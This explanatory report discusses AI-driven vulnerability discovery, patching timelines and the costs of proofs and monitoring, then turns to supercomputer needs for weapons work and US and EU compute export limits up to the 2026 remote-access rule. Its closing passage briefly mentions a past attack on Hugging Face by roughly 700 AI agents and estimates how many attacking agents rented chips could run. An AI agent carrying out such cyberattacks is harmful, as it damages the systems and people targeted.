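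Across all software, the number of newly recorded flaws passed 100,000 on November 13. By the next morning, one public tally had 97,664 for 2026, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck says researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Zero Day Clock notes that part of the long-term growth comes from a change in who can issue the official identifiers, since more organizations can now do so.

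According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, and that share has stayed steady. The total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too.

Other counts show a smaller rise. Talos found that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an annualized increase of about 67% (Greig, 2026, *Google*). So attackers are exploiting more flaws, but that number is probably growing more slowly than the number of flaws found.

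Attackers have exploited two (0.45%) of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The share may be low partly because many of the flaws are new.

### Proving that software is correct

Unlike testing, which can only find flaws, a machine-checked proof can show, within limits, that none are left. Someone writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step.

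The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, its developers announced a proof that covered about 8,700 lines of C and had taken around 20 person-years. At that rate, proving that the 54 million lines of code in DARPA's final are correct would take about 124,000 person-years.

AI could cut this cost a lot. A model can try thousands of proofs, and its failed attempts do no harm because the checker rejects them. Extra compute is therefore more useful for finding proofs than for patching, where a person has to judge whether each fix is right.

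However, people still have to write or check the specification, and a proof that software meets the wrong specification is useless. Most existing software has no specification at all. A proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware and anything else it doesn't cover.

A more modest goal is to prove only that a program never misuses memory. Most of the published flaws that Anthropic lists are memory errors, so such a proof would prevent a large share of them without anyone finding each one. Rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors has a similar effect, but the new version also needs testing.

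### Watching the network

Defenders can also try to catch an attacker who has already got in. Monitoring software records events such as logins and file transfers, and looks for unusual patterns. A language model can read these records and investigate anything suspicious, but reading all of them takes a lot of compute.

Suppose a large company records a billion events a day, at 100 tokens each. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP to process them. At 40% utilization and 8-bit precision, that would take about 290 H100s running all day and cost roughly $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If a simpler program first discards 99% of the events, the cost of running the model falls to about $140 a day, but any attack in the discarded events never reaches the model.

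False alarms are usually a bigger problem. If the model wrongly flags one event in 100,000, the company gets 10,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take over 200 full-time analysts. With more compute, the model could investigate each alarm itself before calling a person. But it can't recognize an attack if the records show nothing unusual, for instance when a spy with a stolen password behaves like the employee it belongs to.

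There are far fewer public results here than for finding flaws. Anthropic gives one example, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account.

### From discovery to installed patch

Suppose a library that plays audio files writes past the end of its memory when a file gives a false length. The flaw may have been there for years, and extra compute can greatly shorten the time until someone finds it.

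Compute helps less with each step after that. A model can quickly build a file that triggers the crash, which confirms the flaw. Then a maintainer has to read the report, which may be one of hundreds waiting. A model can draft a fix in under an hour, but the maintainer has to understand it. Companies that use the library then have to add the new version to their own products. Finally, the owners of those products have to install the update, often after checking that it doesn't break anything else.

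The times in the table are invented for illustration, except for the last row. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a Moody's finding that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

| Stage after discovery | Days now | Days with much more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | 7 | 1 |
| Wait for the maintainer | 14 | 14 |
| Write a fix | 7 | 1 |
| Review, test and release it | 14 | 10 |
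| Install it | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 132 | 116 |

Confirming the flaw and writing the fix become seven times faster, but the total falls by only 12%.

Once the fix is released, attackers can also compare the old and new versions to see what changed, so defenders need to install it quickly. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to make these comparisons. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A US government directive from June gives federal agencies three days to install a fix in the most dangerous cases.

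Pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime, according to former security officials cited in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, the National Security Agency, JPMorgan Chase and several other organizations had outages that seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

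The evidence that AI played a part is weaker. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) repeats a report, based on anonymous sources, that the NSA and Wall Street executives told members of Congress that attempts to fix weaknesses found by AI had caused the outages. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, expects more outages as companies and agencies upgrade old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

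### Who gains more?

Defenders have several advantages. They have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the finished product. A software company can also spend far more than most attackers, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Fixed flaws normally stay fixed, so defenders can run out of flaws to fix in old code. Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off for this reason, although developers keep writing new code with new mistakes.

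The diminishing returns from fuzzing also favor whoever searches first. If defenders remove the flaws that are easy to find, an attacker needs much more compute to find the next one.

The main argument on the other side is that an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100, defenders have fixed each with a probability of 90%, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is

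1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^100 ≈ 63%

If defenders fix 99% of the flaws, this falls to about 10%. So they have to be extremely thorough to be reasonably safe. One flaw isn't always enough for an attacker, though, since a well-designed network can limit what the attacker does next.

Assuming that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is also pessimistic for defenders, because people using similar models tend to find the same flaws. About 23% of the entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates, which VulnCheck thinks happens when findings are left waiting too long. The overlap helps defenders who fix flaws promptly, but a long list of known, unfixed flaws probably contains many that attackers will also find.

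Early access to models should help defenders act first. In July, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. In the invented example above, a little over four months pass between discovering a flaw and installing the fix. So the head start is about long enough to fix one flaw, if defenders find it right away and nobody has a backlog. It's shorter if attackers can already use other capable models. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

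In July, a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The later counts are consistent with that judgment, but they include only attacks that someone noticed.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how quickly the owner of a system can update it. A browser maker with a large security team can fix hundreds of flaws and send the updates to users automatically, so it may well benefit more than attackers do. A hospital or factory with old equipment gets much less from the same compute, and each published fix for software it can't update shows attackers where to look for flaws. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with such aging systems. Money for replacements and staff to install them would help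 these organizations more than a faster computer.

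## Which weapons work needs the fastest computers, and can access to them be limited?

Engineers can design most weapons without one of the world's fastest computers. The clearest exception is maintaining nuclear weapons in a country that no longer tests them. Even so, the United States has restricted exports of fast computers since the early Cold War, and its officials have repeatedly had to decide what speed should trigger the restrictions.

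### Matching weapons to speeds

The US government paid for a study to give that decision a better basis. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), argued that export controls on computers make sense only under three conditions. Some important military work must be impossible, or much worse, without a fast computer. Hostile countries must have the skills to do that work. And governments must be able to keep the computers from spreading.

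The study measured speed in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. One Mtops is roughly a million FLOP/s, but the unit also counts whole-number arithmetic and adjusts for precision.

Goodman and his coauthors looked for a range of speeds in which a limit could work. The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that either governments couldn't control or hostile countries already had. Computers were harder to control if they were small, sold in large numbers through many dealers, or easy for buyers to expand. They put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. About half of the machines on the TOP500 list were faster than that.

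The upper bound came from military needs. If the limit were set above the minimum computing power needed for a particular job, computers capable of doing that job would be available. The researchers therefore asked engineers for the least computing power they needed. This was an unusual question for engineers, who always want more, and some of the answers were rather subjective. The researchers also used data on about 700 Defense Department applications. Above the lower bound, they found one group of uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000. The second group included battlefield surveillance, defense against anti-ship missiles and detailed weather forecasts.

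| Work | Least speed needed (Mtops) | Computer used (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 0.8 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | – | 958 |
| Second-generation nuclear weapons | 1,500, plus test data | – |
| A candidate strike aircraft of the 1990s | 3,485 | 4,864 |
| Modeling the sea floor for shallow-water sonar | 8,000–9,600 | – |
| Making submarines quieter in shallow water | 21,125 | 21,125 |
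| Processing signals from a large towed sonar array | 120,000 | none yet |

More than two-thirds of the weapons development work could run on computers below the lower bound. Codebreaking was no longer a reason to limit access either, since attackers can divide a search for keys among ordinary computers.

For some weapons, computing was never the main obstacle. Goodman and colleagues found that the F-117A's shape depended on the radar frequencies it had to avoid, although people often said the plane had flat surfaces because computers of the time couldn't handle curves. A country copying it would have more trouble with the advanced materials than with the computing. Quieter submarines also need special materials and precise machine tools.

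In 1995, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops would have met all three conditions. But the study projected that the lower bound would rise to about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997, at which point no control could restrict the first group of uses.

The looser export rules that President Bill Clinton announced in October 1995 were based largely on *Building on the Basics*. GAO, Congress's auditor, was not satisfied with the evidence for those rules. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers for military purposes, or what speeds they would need. Goodman's team had measured what American programs needed, which could differ from what other countries needed.

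In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer applied the same method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but few that were at once extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible without a machine that governments could still control.

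### The same work on today's computers

The computing requirements of 1995 are small by today's standards. Making a submarine quieter took at least 2,000 simulations of 10 to 20 hours each on a Cray supercomputer rated at 21,125 Mtops. One of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has a 64-bit peak about 5,700 times as high. Going by peak speed alone, that node could run all 2,000 simulations in 4 to 7 hours. The real gain would be smaller, because these simulations also depend on fast memory.

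Engineers usually respond to a faster computer by making their simulations more detailed, so they still want more speed. But limiting access to supercomputers can no longer prevent another country from repeating the weapons work the United States did in 1995.

Some of the highest requirements in the study were for computers on aircraft and ships. One planned drone needed about 80,000 Mtops to process radar images of a strip 50 km wide, using only the power and space on board. Such uses depend on performance per watt and per kilogram, so the size of the world's largest computer matters little to them. One H100, which needs 1.7 kilowatts with its supporting equipment, is hundreds of times faster than the drone required.

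### Nuclear weapons without tests

The designers of the first nuclear weapons used mechanical calculators, so Goodman and colleagues concluded that controlling computers would do little to stop a country from building a basic weapon. For more advanced weapons, they considered data from nuclear tests more important than computing power. No computer could simulate a nuclear explosion from fundamental physics alone, so American designers relied partly on models fitted to measurements from real explosions.

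The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and began relying on simulations to judge whether its aging weapons would still work. Science & Technology Review's *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported a computing speed of 1.8 teraflop/s and a goal of at least 100 teraflop/s by 2004. The deadline was set partly because the laboratories wanted detailed three-dimensional simulations in place while they still had staff who had designed and tested real weapons.

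Getting from 1.8 to 100 teraflop/s by the end of 2004 required growth of about 1.8× a year. The performance of the fastest machines on the TOP500 was already growing at about that rate, so the target was roughly what a trend line would have predicted. The nuclear program paid for several of the machines that set the trend, so the match isn't independent evidence that trend forecasting works.

Purple was the machine built to meet the target. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Facts on ASCI Purple* gives a delivery date of December 2004 and a contract value of $290 million. The laboratory was still finishing acceptance tests in November 2005, so the machine was about a year late. The contract set a target of 101 teraflop/s for the sum of peak speed on one workload and sustained speed on another. Tech Monitor reported that Purple reached 111 teraflop/s on this measure but only 60.5 on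 Linpack. Another Livermore machine, BlueGene/L, had already passed 100 teraflop/s on Linpack in June 2005.

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, now do this work on El Capitan. They use it mainly for classified simulations of how weapons age and how changes to them would affect their safety and performance. *25 Years of ASC* (2023), a history of the simulation program by NNSA, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, says these simulations inform critical decisions about the weapons.

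El Capitan's theoretical peak is about 28,000 times the old target, which could make the resolution of a simulation about 13 times finer in the same running time. A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates what happens in each, step by step. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions makes eight times as many, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. In general, the work grows with the fourth power of the resolution, and 13^4 is about 28,000.

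Designers can instead use the extra speed to repeat a simulation thousands of times with slightly different assumptions. This shows how much the result depends on properties they don't know exactly, such as how old plutonium behaves under pressure. Checking that the underlying model is right still requires experiments or data from past tests.

That gives countries with a long history of testing an advantage that computers can't easily remove. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45. Even with a machine as fast as El Capitan, Chinese designers would therefore probably have less data than American designers for checking their simulations.

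A country may also decide that it doesn't need so much computing. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that other nuclear states could keep their weapons reliable in simpler ways, such as regularly rebuilding old warheads to a tested design instead of trying to predict how they will age.

### Export limits that kept rising

The first limits on supercomputer exports were informal. Under a 1984 agreement with Japan, the US government began controlling newly developed computers faster than 100 million FLOP/s. Later limits used millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

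| Year | US export limit (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000, for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1991 to 2002, the limit rose about 1.9× a year, almost exactly the growth rate of the fastest supercomputers. The government raised the limit because ordinary computers kept passing it. In 1993, an employee of Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to loosen the rules because the company's workstations had become fast enough to count as supercomputers. Military needs don't explain the increase, because a given simulation never needs a faster computer than it did before, and often needs a slower one as software improves.

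An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested an indexed limit instead. Goodman's team recommended a review at least once a year. Either approach spares companies pointless paperwork but also gives up control over one military use after another.

By the 2000s, buyers could also avoid the limits on single machines by combining small computers. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

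### Newer limits

In October 2022, the US government began requiring licenses for many exports intended for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak performance of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s would reach the 32-bit threshold.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second for AI training. The order covered only clusters whose chips were in one data center and joined by a fast network. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

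The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a threshold for training compute instead of machine speed. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then meet extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, unless it persuades regulators that the model shouldn't be classified this way.

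The largest machines and training runs have passed all three limits.

| Limit | First passed | Current record compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer definition, 10^17 FLOP/s at 64 bits | 2016 | 28 times (El Capitan) |
| Revoked US reporting line, 10^20 operations a second | 2024 | 29 times (Colossus 2, at 8 bits) |
| EU training limit, 10^25 FLOP | by early 2023 | 94 times (GPT-6 Astra) |

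China's Sunway TaihuLight was the first machine to exceed the supercomputer limit, six years before the US adopted the definition. In this case, the government wanted the definition to cover the large machines that China was already building, rather than to stay ahead of the record. Many ordinary scientific computers will soon qualify too. Benhari and colleagues project that the average TOP500 score will reach 130 petaflop/s in 2030, which implies that it will pass the 100 petaflop/s limit in 2029.

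The order behind the 10^20 line didn't specify a precision. At 8 bits, reaching the line takes about 50,500 H100s, and Google's Papillion site had passed it by August 2024. At 16 bits, it takes twice as many. The largest site was just below the 16-bit line in September 2024 and well above it by February 2025, though projecting backward from Colossus at 2.5× a year puts the crossing in June 2024. No known machine had reached the line when Biden signed the order, but it was passed within about a year.

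The EU's limit was below the frontier from the start, because GPT-4 had already used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the limit is now fairly cheap. 1,460 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization could reach it in 100 days, for about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Colossus 2, at its late-November size, could reach it in less than two and a half hours.

Better training methods cause a different problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP about eight months later. The limit therefore covers more and more models far from the frontier, but it could miss a capable one trained unusually efficiently. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can change the limit and designate models below it.

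Whether a limit should rise depends on its purpose. If regulators want to examine only the most advanced models, they have to raise the limit as those models advance. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, they may need to lower the limit as training methods improve, or test for the ability directly.

### Who has the machines?

In the 1990s, exporters of very fast computers usually sold them to governments or universities. Companies now own most of the AI computing that researchers can identify. Their share of AI supercomputer performance in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of it in 2025, and China was second with 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and the missing machines may be distributed differently.

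*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye ruled out one of its three zones because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two had four buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for an estimated 286 MW of IT power. Three of the buildings seemed to be running. In one satellite image, colored "ghosts" around the fans showed that the fans were turning.

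To work out which chips the buildings contained, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips come into use four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 of an older type. The total was 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November, with a range of 3% to 13% that reflects only the uncertainty about Horinger. Epoch AI later raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers the central estimate to 5.5%. If the four buildings have equal power, the three in use provide about 380 H100e per megawatt, a third of the figure for Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity but gets much less AI computing from each megawatt.

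Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict its most important ways to expand.

China has done much better in scientific computing. LineShine, which leads the TOP500, is a domestic design, as TaihuLight was. Under the 1995 method, a limit has to be above the speed of any machine a rival already has. A limit on 64-bit speed for China would now have to be above the speed of the fastest machine on the list, so no useful limit remains. The United States can still try to restrict how many such machines China builds, or how quickly, but it can no longer deny China that speed.

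AI computing is different because a limit could matter across the wide gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. The chips are easier to smuggle because they are small and companies have sold millions of them. But very few companies can make the best chips or their memory, so governments have some control over the supply. In the 1990s, by contrast, clusters of ordinary computers weakened export controls because so many companies made the parts.

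### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't buy the best chips may be able to rent them in another country. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent is renting 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle for five years. That works out at about $1.60 per chip-hour. Neither company has said which chips they are, but if they are at least as fast as H100s, the deal gives Tencent more computing power than Horinger has.

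Such deals used to fall outside export rules. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014. Data centers could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

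The US both loosened and reinforced its chip export controls in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Officials would consider license applications case by case instead of presuming they should refuse them. In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses for advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

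The rule on remote access took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later uses them this way.

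"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits, because halving the precision doubles the speed. Scoring chips this way avoids the ambiguity in the 10^20 threshold. The limit equals about 760 H100s, so Tencent's 100,000 chips would total more than 130 times the limit if they are as fast as H100s.

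Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deals contestable, so companies may challenge them.

In 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, 760 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, half the EU's limit and a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. A customer could try to rent slightly less than the rule's limit at each of many sites, but training one model across them requires a network, and the rule adds together linked data centers that share their work. The rule should therefore make it much harder to train a leading model on rented American chips, provided that suppliers identify their customers and the government enforces it.

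The rule will do less to prevent the use of finished models. Agents attacking different targets don't need linked data centers, and a customer just under the limit can still run many of them. By the earlier estimates of 1.4 to 10 agents per chip, 760 H100s could run about 1,100 to 7,600 agents at once, compared with about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face.
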